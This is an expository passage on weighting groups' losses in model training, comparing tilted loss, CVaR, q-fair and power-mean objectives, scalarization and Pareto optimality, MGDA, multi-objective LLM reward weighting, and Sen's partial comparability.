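For small t, the tilted loss is close to the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses across groups. Model C's average loss is 0.01 higher than model A's, but its variance is 0.0081, compared with 0.0324 for A, so C's tilted loss should fall below A's at a t of about 0.8. The exact formula gives the same figure. The approximation is inaccurate at large t. Above a t of about 11, it gives model A a loss of more than 0.46, which no weighting of its two groups can produce.

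### Three other dials

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss of the worst-served fraction α of people. Suppose the two groups are equally large, everyone in a group has the group's loss, and α is 0.8. Under model A, the worst-served 80% are then all of group 2 and three-fifths of group 1. Their average loss is 0.625 × 0.46 + 0.375 × 0.10 = 0.325.

This is a hedge too, with a cap in place of a penalty. CVaR equals the highest weighted loss over all weightings in which no group's weight exceeds rᵢ/α. With equal reference weights and α = 5/6, the cap is 0.6, which gives exactly the admissible range from 0.4 to 0.6 that led to model C at the start. For training, it is easier to minimize an equivalent formula over both the model and an extra number γ:

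γ + (1/α) × (r₁ × max(L₁ − γ, 0) + … + rₘ × max(Lₘ − γ, 0))

Some methods train only on the examples with the highest losses. This amounts to CVaR over examples and needs no group labels. But mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so these methods may concentrate on errors in the data.

Q-fair federated learning, a milder relative of agnostic federated learning, raises each client's loss to a power before averaging:

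(r₁L₁^(q+1) + … + rₘLₘ^(q+1)) / (q + 1)

Setting q to 0 gives the average loss. During training, each client's effective weight is proportional to rᵢLᵢ^q, so at q = 1 a client with twice the loss counts twice as much relative to its reference weight.

Researchers who work with rewards often use the power mean. If the m groups have positive rewards x₁, …, xₘ, it is

((x₁^p + … + xₘ^p) / m)^(1/p)

The power mean of the rewards, with exponent p, is the ordinary average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare. As p goes to −∞, it becomes the lowest reward.

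The table shows which of the original four models each objective selects when the reference weights are equal. For the power mean, the reward is a group's accuracy, which is one minus its error rate.

| Objective | Selects A | Selects C | Selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted loss | t below 0.8 | t from 0.8 to 13.6 | t above 13.6 |
| Conditional value at risk | α above 0.90 | α from 0.65 to 0.90 | α below 0.65 |
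| Q-fair loss | q below 0.2 | q from 0.2 to 4.3 | q above 4.3 |
| Power mean of accuracy | p above 0.4 | p from −8.3 to 0.4 | p below −8.3 |

Increasing any of the four parameters selects the models in the same order, but the parameters' values mean different things. If the developer records losses as percentages, the tilted loss switches from A to C at t = 0.008 instead of 0.8, while the q-fair thresholds don't change. Adding the same constant to every loss moves the q-fair thresholds but not the tilted ones. A value of t or q that worked well on one task is therefore a poor guide to what will work on the next.

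How strongly to favour the group with the highest number is a separate decision from whether that number is a loss or a regret. Methods that set this strength with an adjustable parameter therefore also work on regret. If the regrets from the previous section replace the losses, the tilted loss selects A when t is below about 7.7 and C when t is above it, and never selects B.

### From 2020 to 2026

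Li and colleagues' 2020 experiments used small models, so they are mainly of historical interest. In one, they compressed the records of credit-card customers into a few dimensions, with customers of high and low education as the two groups. Each group's loss was its reconstruction error minus the lowest error possible for that group with the same number of dimensions. The gap between the two losses narrowed at t = 10 and nearly closed at t = 200, where the result matched that of an earlier minimax method that was harder to compute.

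Li and colleagues also used two tilts at once. In a classification task with HIV data, they made one class 20 times rarer than the other and shuffled 30% of the labels. A negative tilt on individual examples reduced the influence of those with high losses, which were often mislabelled, and a positive tilt on the classes protected the rare one. Accuracy on the rare class was 77.8%, compared with 24.0% for average-loss training and 56.5% for the best of the other methods. Overall accuracy also rose, from 83.1% to 90.0%. With clean labels, the method beat the next best by only 3 points on the rare class, so most of its advantage came from handling noisy labels.

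That use of negative tilt needs care when the data are people's opinions. In another test, 20 simulated annotators always labelled pictures correctly and 80 labelled them at random. Applying a tilt of −2 across annotators gave the same accuracy as removing the random ones. But an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority also has a high loss, so a negative tilt would give that person's answers less weight too.

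For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising t above zero never increases the trained model's highest loss and never decreases its average loss. Training takes longer at high values of t because the objective curves more sharply, so the optimizer must take smaller steps.

Newer algorithms show how much easier it can be to compute a compromise between average and worst-group loss than to minimize worst-group loss itself. Cao and colleagues include an optional penalty of strength ν in their group DRO problem for a single neuron. With the KL penalty, ν plays the role of 1/t. Their bound on the number of training steps grows like the smaller of log(1/ε)/√ν and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Without a penalty, the bound grows like 1/ε.

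For linear regression, Manoj and Patel raise each group's root mean squared error to a power p, which is equivalent to q-fair loss with q = p/2 − 1. Setting p = 2 gives the average squared loss, and larger values move the objective toward worst-group loss. The number of linear systems their algorithm solves depends on the target error ε only through log(1/ε), but it also increases with p.

They advise against values of p above log₂ m, where m is the number of groups, because their objective is already within a factor of two of the highest group error at that point. But minimizing the objective can still select a different model than minimizing the highest group error would. With two groups, log₂ m is 1, yet if we treat the losses in the four-model table as squared errors, the objective doesn't select B until p reaches about 10.5.

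Their test on real data compares only the two extremes, average-loss training and worst-group training. It predicted income in the 50 American states and Puerto Rico from ten features. Average-loss training gave a mean squared error of 108.2 on average and 138.1 in California, the worst region. Worst-group training brought every region to between about 107 and 114. The highest loss therefore fell by about 24, while the average rose by about 4, to about 112, based on the ratio they report between the highest and the mean loss. When worst-group training raises the average loss so little, a developer has less reason to choose a compromise between the two.

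### Who sets the dial?

Li and colleagues chose positive values of t by testing eight settings, from 0.1 to 200, on validation data. A developer who does this must already have a way to score the results. Scoring by average loss favours a low t and scoring by worst-group loss favours a high one, so validation data cannot determine how much one group's loss should matter relative to another's.

The data can help choose the tilt when the goal is already fixed. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, use error bounds to choose a negative tilt for regression with noisy data. They use the tilt only as a means of getting a low average loss on new examples.

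If the dial is meant to account for uncertainty about the future mix of users, CVaR is the easiest version to set. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users today and the developer thinks it might grow to 30%. The cap should then be three times the reference weight, so α is 1/3. But the same factor applies to every group, so a group with 40% of users could receive all the weight. A developer with a separate forecast range for each group should use those ranges as the admissible set instead. The tilted loss has no such cap. Its weights depend on the gap between the groups' losses, so at t = 5 it puts 0.86 of the weight on group 2 under model A but 0.71 under model C.

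The choice of reference weights can matter as much as the setting of the dial. Li and colleagues weight groups by size in their group-level formula, while Cao and colleagues start from equal weights. If the reference weights follow group size, a setting that looks cautious may do very little for a small minority. Suppose group 2 were only 1% of users. CVaR with α = 0.5 would then give it at most 2% of the weight. Under model A, the tilted loss would need a t of about 12.8 to give group 2 half the weight, which it would already have at t = 0 with equal reference weights.

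A developer might also base the strength of the tilt on another parameter. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply the tilt to rewards when a developer has several reward models and doesn't know which to trust. The effective reward is −β × log(mean of e^(−r/β)), where r is the reward from each model. It approaches the mean reward when β is large and the lowest reward when β is near zero. They set β to the value of the existing RLHF parameter that keeps the trained model close to the original one, though they acknowledge that the two parameters do different jobs and need not be equal.

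Their uncertainty is about errors in the reward models. If each reward model represented a different group of people, the formula would be the same, but β would determine how much the least satisfied group counts. β was chosen to keep training stable, which is a poor basis for setting that group's weight.

### Offering a few policies instead of one

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) suggest postponing the choice of p. They train a small portfolio of policies (rules for how a system acts) so that for every p from −∞ to 1, some policy in the portfolio achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible power mean. This α is unrelated to the one in CVaR. In the four-model table, model C alone achieves at least 93.9% of the best power mean of accuracy at every p, and the better of B and C achieves at least 98.6%.

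The algorithm starts at a p so low that the power mean is close to the lowest reward, and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the highest p at which this policy is still good enough, trains a new policy for that p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. The search doesn't have to test every p, because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's power mean at one p is at least α times the best power mean at a higher p, the policy is good enough for every p between them.

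Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to

log κ / log(1/α)

where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The number of groups doesn't appear in this bound. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly doubles it.

The portfolios were tested on three problems: dividing aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster, choosing which women in an Indian maternal-health programme should get a call from a health worker, and sharing a simulated taxi among four routes. The table shows each portfolio's worst result over a grid of settings, as a percentage of the best power mean.

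| Portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 policy | 70.6 | 92.4 | 66 |
| 2 policies | 90.4 | 98.2 | 61 |
| 3 policies | 93.7 | 98.2 | 97 |
| 3 policies, settings of p picked at random | 89.2 | 92.9 | 65 |

Two or three policies were enough to come close to the best at every setting. Choosing p carefully made a large difference only for the taxi, where the results were also erratic, probably because reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best policy. Building the three-policy health portfolio required solving 15 optimization problems, while a method that solved only three achieved 93.8%. The researchers kept these problems manageable by choosing from policies they had already trained, but a developer of large language models might need a new training run for each problem.

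The percentages depend on where the reward scale starts. If we measure accuracy in the four-model table from the 50% that guessing would achieve, model C's guarantee falls from 93.9% to 75%. Conversely, adding a large constant to every reward brings κ close to 1, so a single policy appears to suffice. This is a serious problem for RLHF because the zero point of a reward model is usually arbitrary.

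Policies with nearly the same power mean can also treat individual groups very differently. At a p of about 0.4, models A and C tie, yet A is 10 points more accurate for group 1 and 8 points less accurate for group 2. In the health programme, the three policies in a portfolio favoured different age and education brackets, so the staff would still have had to decide whom to favour. The power mean formula gives every group the same weight. A portfolio can therefore show what happens as concern for the worst-off increases, but it leaves out policies that are best only if some groups have a stronger claim than others.

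## Can a weighted sum find every efficient compromise?

A developer could look for models that suit groups with unequal claims by training on a weighted sum of the groups' losses, called linear scalarization, and repeating the training under many weightings. If all the weights are positive, the model with the lowest sum is Pareto-optimal, because any model that was better for one group and no worse for the rest would have a lower sum. But some Pareto-optimal models may not have the lowest sum under any weighting.

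### Three options and two groups

Suppose a developer has three options with these losses:

| Option | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Z is Pareto-optimal because switching to X or Y makes one group worse off. It also has the smallest worst-group loss, so training on the worst-off group would select it. If group 1's weight is w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for X and w for Y. The smaller of these is never above 0.5, while Z's weighted loss is always 0.6, so no weighted sum selects Z. Hedging always matches some fixed weighting in the convex case, but it doesn't here.

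If we plot the options with one group's loss on each axis, Z lies above the line from X to Y. If Z's loss were 0.45 for each group, it would lie below the line, and any weight on group 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. Model C in the four-model table lies below the line from A to B, and weights on group 1 from about 0.24 to 0.44 select it. If C's loss for group 2 were 0.42 instead of 0.38, C would still be Pareto-optimal, but no weighting would select it.

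When the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of them, though some of the weights may be zero. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) state this standard theorem in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* Like the theorem about hedging, it doesn't cover neural networks.

### What randomizing changes

The developer could also flip a fair coin for each question and answer it with X or Y. Each group's expected loss is then 0.5, which is lower than Z's 0.6. Z is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't matter that the weighted sum never selects it. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomizing solves this problem for networks in general. A random mixture of two networks has the weighted average of their losses, so mixtures fill in the straight line between the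 two networks' points. Every Pareto-optimal mixture then minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

The mixture is better than Z if expected loss is all that matters, but it may not be if variation in loss matters too. Each answer under the mixture has a loss of 0 or 1, while Z's loss is always 0.6. If the developer flips the coin only once for the whole deployment, one group gets everything it wants and the other gets nothing.

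In reinforcement learning, policies can randomize their actions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy if all randomized policies are available, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), when there are K costs to minimize, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to optimize any overall objective that always improves when one cost falls and the others stay the same. Language models also choose their words at random, but a network of limited size can't represent every randomized policy, so these results don't establish whether weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal language model.

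Even when a compromise minimizes a weighted sum, other options may tie with it, so the weights alone can't select it. For example, no weighting makes the even mixture of X and Y the only optimum. At equal weights, every mixture of X and Y has a weighted loss of 0.5, including one that uses X 90% of the time. At a weight of 0.51 on group 1, only pure X is optimal.

Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted regret:

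max( λ₁ × regret of group 1, λ₂ × regret of group 2 )

If λ₁ is 0.7 and λ₂ is 0.3, the best mixture uses X 70% of the time, so that both terms equal 0.21. If λ₁ is 0.5, the best mixture uses X half the time. If randomizing isn't allowed, the method selects Z for any λ₁ between 0.375 and 0.625. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying these weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not. When several policies tie, however, the method can return one that isn't Pareto-optimal, as plain minimax can.

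### Multiple-gradient descent

Another approach avoids choosing weights in advance. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that improves the model for every group at once. Sener and Koltun brought it to multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and each task plays the part of a group. A task's gradient is the direction in parameter space in which its loss rises fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. The algorithm repeats these steps:

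1. Compute the gradients g₁, …, gₘ of the m losses.
2. Find non-negative weights α₁, …, αₘ, summing to one, that make the vector d = α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ as short as possible.
3. Stop if d has length zero.
4. Otherwise, move the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to d.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss gradients are (2, 0) for group 1 and (0, 1) for group 2. The shortest combination has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives d = (0.4, 0.8). Subtracting 0.1 × d from the parameters lowers each group's loss by about 0.08.

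The step helps every group because d is the shortest combination of the groups' gradients. If moving against d failed to lower some group's loss, shifting a little weight to that group's gradient would produce a shorter combination, which contradicts the choice of d. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Désidéri's proof that either d is zero or the step improves every objective.

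When d is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary, meaning no small change lowers all the losses at once, but a very different model might still be better for everybody. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, note that finding a Pareto-optimal solution is computationally intractable in general when losses are not convex, so researchers often settle for a Pareto-stationary one.

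Stationarity doesn't show that a compromise is fair, either. In the earlier example with a single number θ, group 1 wants θ = 0 and group 2 wants θ = 1. The two gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so all of these values are stationary, and the one MGDA reaches depends on where it starts. If it starts at the average-loss solution, θ = 0.1, it stops at once, close to group 1's ideal. With small steps, it ends at group 1's ideal if it starts at −1 and at group 2's ideal if it starts at 2.

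The weights in step 2 don't indicate what is fair, because they favour the group with the shorter gradient, which may already be well served. They also depend on the units used for each group's losses. Halving the unit for group 1 doubles its gradient to (4, 0) and lowers its weight from 0.2 to about 0.06. In a weighted sum, the same change would increase group 1's influence.

Lin, Zhen and colleagues object in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) that MGDA gives the developer no systematic way to specify a trade-off. In ten runs on an artificial problem, MGDA found only solutions near the middle of the Pareto front (the losses of all the Pareto-optimal models). Their method divides the possible losses into regions and looks for one solution in each, so the developer can choose from a range of compromises.

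Other variants change how the gradients combine. Gradient surgery removes the part of one task's gradient that points against another's. A Nash bargaining method takes the step that maximizes the product of the tasks' improvements, just as the Nash solution maximizes the product of the groups' gains. Both methods change the path of training, but neither determines how much weight each group deserves.

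### Do these methods beat a tuned weighted sum?

Xin and colleagues tested this on translation from English, with about 41 million training examples for French and 26 million for Chinese. They chose a small network so that the languages would compete for its capacity. For the weighted sum, they trained 54 models, using nine mixes of the two languages, from 10% to 90% French, and six learning rates for each mix. They compared these with MGDA, gradient surgery and three other specialized methods.

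Every specialized method ended up on the trade-off curve that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs, their weights hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. They were also slow, with MGDA running 4.8 training steps a second compared with 11.5 for the weighted sum. A weighted sum with a network four times as deep ran 5.5 steps a second and did better on both languages, so a larger network was a better use of the extra computation.

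The weighted sum did even better with French and Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples. A mix of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best results on new text for both languages. The specialized methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues also found that careless tuning could explain earlier claims of progress. On CelebA, with 40 facial attributes as separate tasks, the average test error was 9.2% for the weighted sum, 9.4% for gradient surgery and 9.5% for MGDA. Earlier papers had reported errors from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA on the same data. In the translation task, varying the learning rate across only three values caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed.

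Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They found, according to Xin and colleagues, that even equal weights matched the specialized methods on popular benchmarks when the network was carefully regularized. Kurin and colleagues argue that this is because the specialized methods act as regularizers, while Xin and colleagues think the methods mostly pick different points on the same curve. Careful weighting worked better than equal weights on *CityScapes*, a set of street scenes. One task's loss was about ten times the other's, and most of the best compromises gave the larger loss less than 20% of the weight.

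### A proof that weighted sums miss balanced models

Hu and colleagues studied a simple linear network for k tasks. A shared layer computes q numbers from the input, and the network predicts each task's outcome from a separate weighted sum of those numbers. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the weights given to the tasks' losses don't matter. If q is smaller, the network is under-parameterized, and lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

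Each task has a set of best linear predictions on the training data. For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the shape of the Pareto front, that weighted sums reach the whole front if and only if the developer can reverse the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Reversing signs doesn't change what the network can fit, because each task can multiply the shared number by a negative weight. Hu and colleagues also prove a related condition for q = k − 1 but leave the cases in between open.

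An invented example shows how weighted sums can miss a balanced model. Suppose there are three tasks whose best predictions vary equally, and each pair has a correlation of −0.25. Reversing one task's sign leaves the other two negatively correlated, so the condition fails. With q = 1, a balanced network can capture about 36% of the variation in each task's best predictions. A lopsided network can capture 83% for any one task and 21% for each of the others. Choosing at random among the three lopsided networks would capture 42% for each task on average, so under any weighting at least one of them scores higher than the balanced network. The balanced network is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it, as with option Z.

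Hu and colleagues then tested the theory on data from a robot arm, using a network with q = 1. They chose three torque-prediction tasks that violate the condition and trained with 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered where the network performed well on only one or two tasks, leaving much of the middle of the front empty. MGDA and a faster version of it found balanced solutions there. This is good evidence that weighted sums can miss compromises in practice, but only in a network that passes a single number to all its tasks.

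The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and, mostly, different numbers of tasks. With two tasks and q = 1, Hu and colleagues' condition always holds, since reversing one sign removes any negative correlation. The translation and street-scene experiments each had only two tasks. Their networks were not linear, so the theorem doesn't explain the results, but in the theory the problem appears only with three or more tasks, so experiments with two are a weak test of it. CelebA had 40 tasks, but Xin and colleagues reported the average error over all of them, which wouldn't show whether the weighted sum had missed a balanced model.

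The proof gives a developer with many groups and a small model a reason to try at least one method that is not a weighted sum. If the model is large, tuning the weights and the learning rate is the better first step. *AutoScale* (2025) describes the same division between theory and practice and treats the effort needed to find good weights as the main open problem. Its method looks for them within a single training run.

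### Changing the weights while a language model trains

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, and the model may learn some much faster than others. Dynamic reward weighting adjusts how much each reward counts as training proceeds. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

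In one version, the developer supplies the weights. The method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, using a larger factor when a new state of the model extends the best trade-offs found so far. The ratio between the three rewards never changes, so this version mostly adjusts how strongly the model learns at each step. It beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons (three weightings with three training algorithms). In the best case for accuracy, the share of correct answers rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. A second version, for developers without stated preferences, shifts the weights toward objectives whose gradients suggest the most overall improvement. Lu and colleagues report that it produced better trade-offs than fixed weights.

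Lu and Jiang (2026) report less encouraging results from a broader comparison in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They tested nine methods on small open models, including fixed weights, dynamic weighting, MGDA and Nash bargaining. On mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, meaning that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. The objective that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of those 19 runs used two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only fixed weights led to interference, though one other method failed to learn at all. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

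Competition between the rewards caused most of the damage. A Qwen2.5 model answered 53.5% of questions correctly after training on accuracy alone, but 35.9% after training on all three rewards with fixed weights. On a summarization task, fixed weights shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. The summaries became more faithful to the source but covered almost none of it.

Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a rule. A small training step raises an objective if, among the answers the model currently gives, those with a higher total score also tend to do better on that objective. If short answers get higher total scores but are less often correct, training lowers accuracy. The rule covers only one step at a time, and it didn't predict the fall in accuracy on the mathematics problems or the collapse of the summaries.

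Their method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when this link becomes too weak. In its best setting, it raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, but responses were somewhat longer. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. COVER starts from equal weights, so part of the gain may come from valuing accuracy more, which a fixed sum with tuned weights could also do. COVER didn't prevent the summaries from collapsing.

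Two other papers favour alternatives to a fixed sum. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports that linear scalarization often pushed a language model toward the edges of the Pareto front, and that Tchebycheff scalarization was more stable. *SAW* (2026) weights each reward by how much it varies within a batch of answers relative to its average, because rewards the model has nearly finished learning add mostly noise. It reports consistent gains with two training algorithms on two kinds of task.

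The rewards in these experiments mostly measure qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and length. If each reward instead represented the preferences of a group of people, a rule based on how much each reward varies could neglect a group that the model serves poorly. A group's reward may hardly vary because the model already pleases its members, or because none of the model's current answers do.

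## What changes if a model is preferred only when all admissible weights agree?

Training has to improve a single number, so most of the methods described so far end up with one set of weights, whether a developer chose them or an algorithm found them. Comparing existing models doesn't require a single set. A developer can rank one model above another only when it has the lower weighted loss under every weighting that seems reasonable, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

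### Sen's proposal

The idea comes from welfare economics, which usually assumed that different people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that people often make judgments that need something in between, and developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, quotes one of Sen's examples. Most of us would readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Denying this would require giving Nero's pleasure an enormous weight.

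Roberts also gives the formal version, which lets us multiply each person's utility (a measure of how well off they are) by a positive number β and add a constant. The constants cancel when we compare two options, leaving the βs to act as weights. No person's β may be less than b times anyone else's, where b is between 0 and 1. At b = 1 everybody counts equally, and as b approaches 0 almost any weighting is allowed. Sen ranks one option above another only if it ranks higher under every admissible choice of βs.

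Economists call a ranking of this kind a quasi-ordering, and Sen used the term in the title of a chapter in his book of the same year, *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970). It is transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. For models and losses, the definition has two parts:

- Model x is at least as good as model y if x's weighted loss is no higher than y's under every admissible weighting.
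- Model x ranks above model y if, in addition, x's weighted loss is lower under at least one admissible weighting.

If the admissible set contains a single weighting, each model has one weighted loss, so the ranking is complete, though it may include ties. If the set contains every weighting, the result is the Pareto ranking, in which x is at least as good as y exactly when x's loss is no higher than y's for any group. This condition is necessary because some weightings put all the weight on one group. It is sufficient because if x's loss is no higher for any group, its weighted sum can't be higher either.

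Shrinking the set of admissible weights leaves fewer weights that could disagree about a pair of models. Unranked pairs can therefore become ranked, but ranked pairs stay ranked, though a strict ranking can become a tie. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) accordingly places Sen's ranking between the Pareto ranking and the complete ranking by a weighted sum. *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference* (Fine, 1996) likewise finds that the sum of utilities ranks more pairs as the range of admissible utilities narrows.

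Sen's bound leads to a simple test. Suppose switching from model y to model x lowers some groups' losses by G in total and raises the others' by T. The admissible weighting least favourable to x gives weight b to each group whose loss falls and weight 1 to each group whose loss rises. So x is at least as good as y under all admissible weightings exactly when T is no more than b × G. The table applies this test to the four models.

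| Switch | Total improvement | Total worsening | Smallest b that ranks the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| D to B | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| D to A | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| B to C | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| B to A | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| C to A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

With no limit on the weights, the only settled comparisons are B above D and C above D. Once b reaches 0.8, all six pairs have a ranking, even though the developer still doesn't know the exact weights. This agrees with Sen's (1999) remark in his Nobel lecture that social choice may not need very precise comparisons between people.

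The bound is symmetric, so it suits a developer who thinks the weights are roughly equal. A developer who puts group 2's weight between 0.55 and 0.7 needs a different set. The definition works for any set. Because weighted loss is linear in the weights, a developer only needs to compare two models at the set's corners, which with two groups are the two ends of the range.

So if two stakeholders propose weights of 0.4 and 0.6, admitting every weight in between doesn't change the ranking. With three or more groups, a developer may also admit combinations of weights that are not mixtures of the proposals, as the healthcare study mentioned at the start did for its criteria. This can leave more pairs of models unranked.

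### Group 2's weight between 0.4 and 0.6

With two groups, b = 2/3 allows group 2's weight to range from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the first section. The table shows each model's weighted loss at both ends of this range, and its highest weighted loss and highest regret over the range. Regret here is calculated for each weighting instead of each group. It is the model's weighted loss minus the lowest weighted loss among the four models at that weighting.

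| Model | Loss at 0.4 | Loss at 0.6 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.244 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.028 |
| D | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.120 |

Suppose a developer considers only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. Models A and C both have a lower loss than B at each end of that range, and so at every weighting the developer accepts. But group DRO selects B, so a developer who minimizes worst-group loss to be safe ends up with a model that is worse than both A and C by the developer's own standards. This objection doesn't apply to someone who chose B on Rawls's grounds, because that person never accepted the range.

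Models A and C remain unranked because A has the lower weighted loss when group 2's weight is below about 0.56, and C has the lower one above that. A developer who has to release one of them can hedge, but which model they release then depends on how they hedge. Minimizing the worst weighted loss selects C, whose worst loss is 0.308, compared with 0.316 for A. Minimizing the worst regret selects A, whose worst regret is 0.008, compared with 0.028 for C.

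The two hedges lead to different choices because they use different parts of the table. Both models have their highest loss when group 2's weight is 0.6, so the hedge on losses compares them only there, where C is slightly better. A's larger advantage at 0.4 doesn't affect the result. The hedge on regret compares the extra loss each model could cause if it were the wrong choice, which is at most 0.008 for A and 0.028 for C.

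Adding 0.30 to group 1's loss under every model, as in the section on regret, would not change the regrets or the unanimous rankings. But A's worst weighted loss would then be 0.436 and C's 0.452, so the hedge on losses would switch to A.

### Why a hedge never overrules a unanimous ranking

Both hedges put A and C above B, and B above D. This is no coincidence. Suppose x has a lower weighted loss than y under every weighting in a compact admissible set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edges. A hedge over that set will not pick y, for the following reasons:

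1. The weighted loss of x changes continuously with the weights, so some weighting in the set makes it highest. Call this weighting w*.
2. At w*, the loss of y is higher than the loss of x.
3. The worst loss of y is at least its loss at w*, so it is higher than the worst loss of x.

With finitely many models, the same steps work for regret, because at any given weighting the developer subtracts the same benchmark from both losses.

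A model that beats another under every admissible weighting is guaranteed a better worst case only if the set of weights includes its edges. Model F, from the section on minimax fairness, has losses of 0.20 for group 1 and 0.34 for group 2, while B has losses of 0.33 and 0.34. If group 2's weight can be anything below 1 but not 1 itself, F beats B under every admissible weighting. But as that weight approaches 1, both models' weighted losses approach 0.34 without reaching it, so neither model has the better worst case.

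Including a weight of exactly 1 doesn't help, because F and B tie there, so F is no longer strictly better at every weighting. A developer can fix this by breaking ties with a weighting from inside the range, such as 0.5. This works because the difference between two models' weighted losses is linear in the weights, so if it never favours B and sometimes favours F, it favours F everywhere except possibly at an edge of the range.

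A hedge therefore completes the incomplete ranking. Apart from ties of this kind, it keeps the strict rankings on which all the weightings agree, and it also ranks the pairs on which they disagree. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, hedging on losses gives the order C, A, B, D, and hedging on regret gives A, C, B, D. Roberts describes another way to complete the ranking, which is to estimate the expected sum of utilities. If the developer has a probability for each possible weighting, this is the same as using the average weighting. An average of 0.5 for group 2 would put A first, and an average of 0.58 would put C first. Roberts notes that such estimates involve some conjecture.

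The guarantee holds only if the hedge stays within the admissible set. Group DRO hedges over all weightings, so it can prefer a model that loses under every weighting from 0.4 to 0.6. A tilted loss doesn't cap its weights, and at settings above 13.6 it selects B too. Hedging over part of the admissible set preserves the guarantee, because a model that loses under every admissible weighting also loses under every weighting in that part.

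### The theorem of 2010

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) proved a parallel result about one person choosing under uncertainty. The person doesn't know which state of the world will occur and has a set of priors, each assigning a probability to every state. In our problem, states correspond to groups, priors to weightings and the person's options to models. An option with the same result in every state corresponds to a model with the same loss for every group, which we call an even model.

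The person has two rankings. One contains the preferences that are rational in the sense that the person could convince others of them, and it may be incomplete. The other guides the actual decision, so it must be complete, and it is rational if nobody can convince the person that it is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues assume that both rankings are transitive and continuous, that neither treats all options as equal, and that an option at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. The remaining axioms are more specific:

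- The incomplete ranking compares all options that give the same result in every state.
- Independence, for the incomplete ranking: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- Certainty independence, for the complete ranking: the same holds if the third option gives the same result in every state.
- Consistency: if the incomplete ranking puts one option at least as high as another, so does the complete ranking.
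- Caution: unless the incomplete ranking puts an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, the complete ranking puts the certain one at least as high.

These axioms hold exactly when a single closed, convex set of priors and a single utility scale can represent both rankings. The incomplete ranking puts one option at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. The complete ranking compares options by their lowest expected utility over the same set, which is the maximin rule. In our terms, the incomplete ranking is the intersection quasi-ordering, and the complete ranking minimizes the worst weighted loss.

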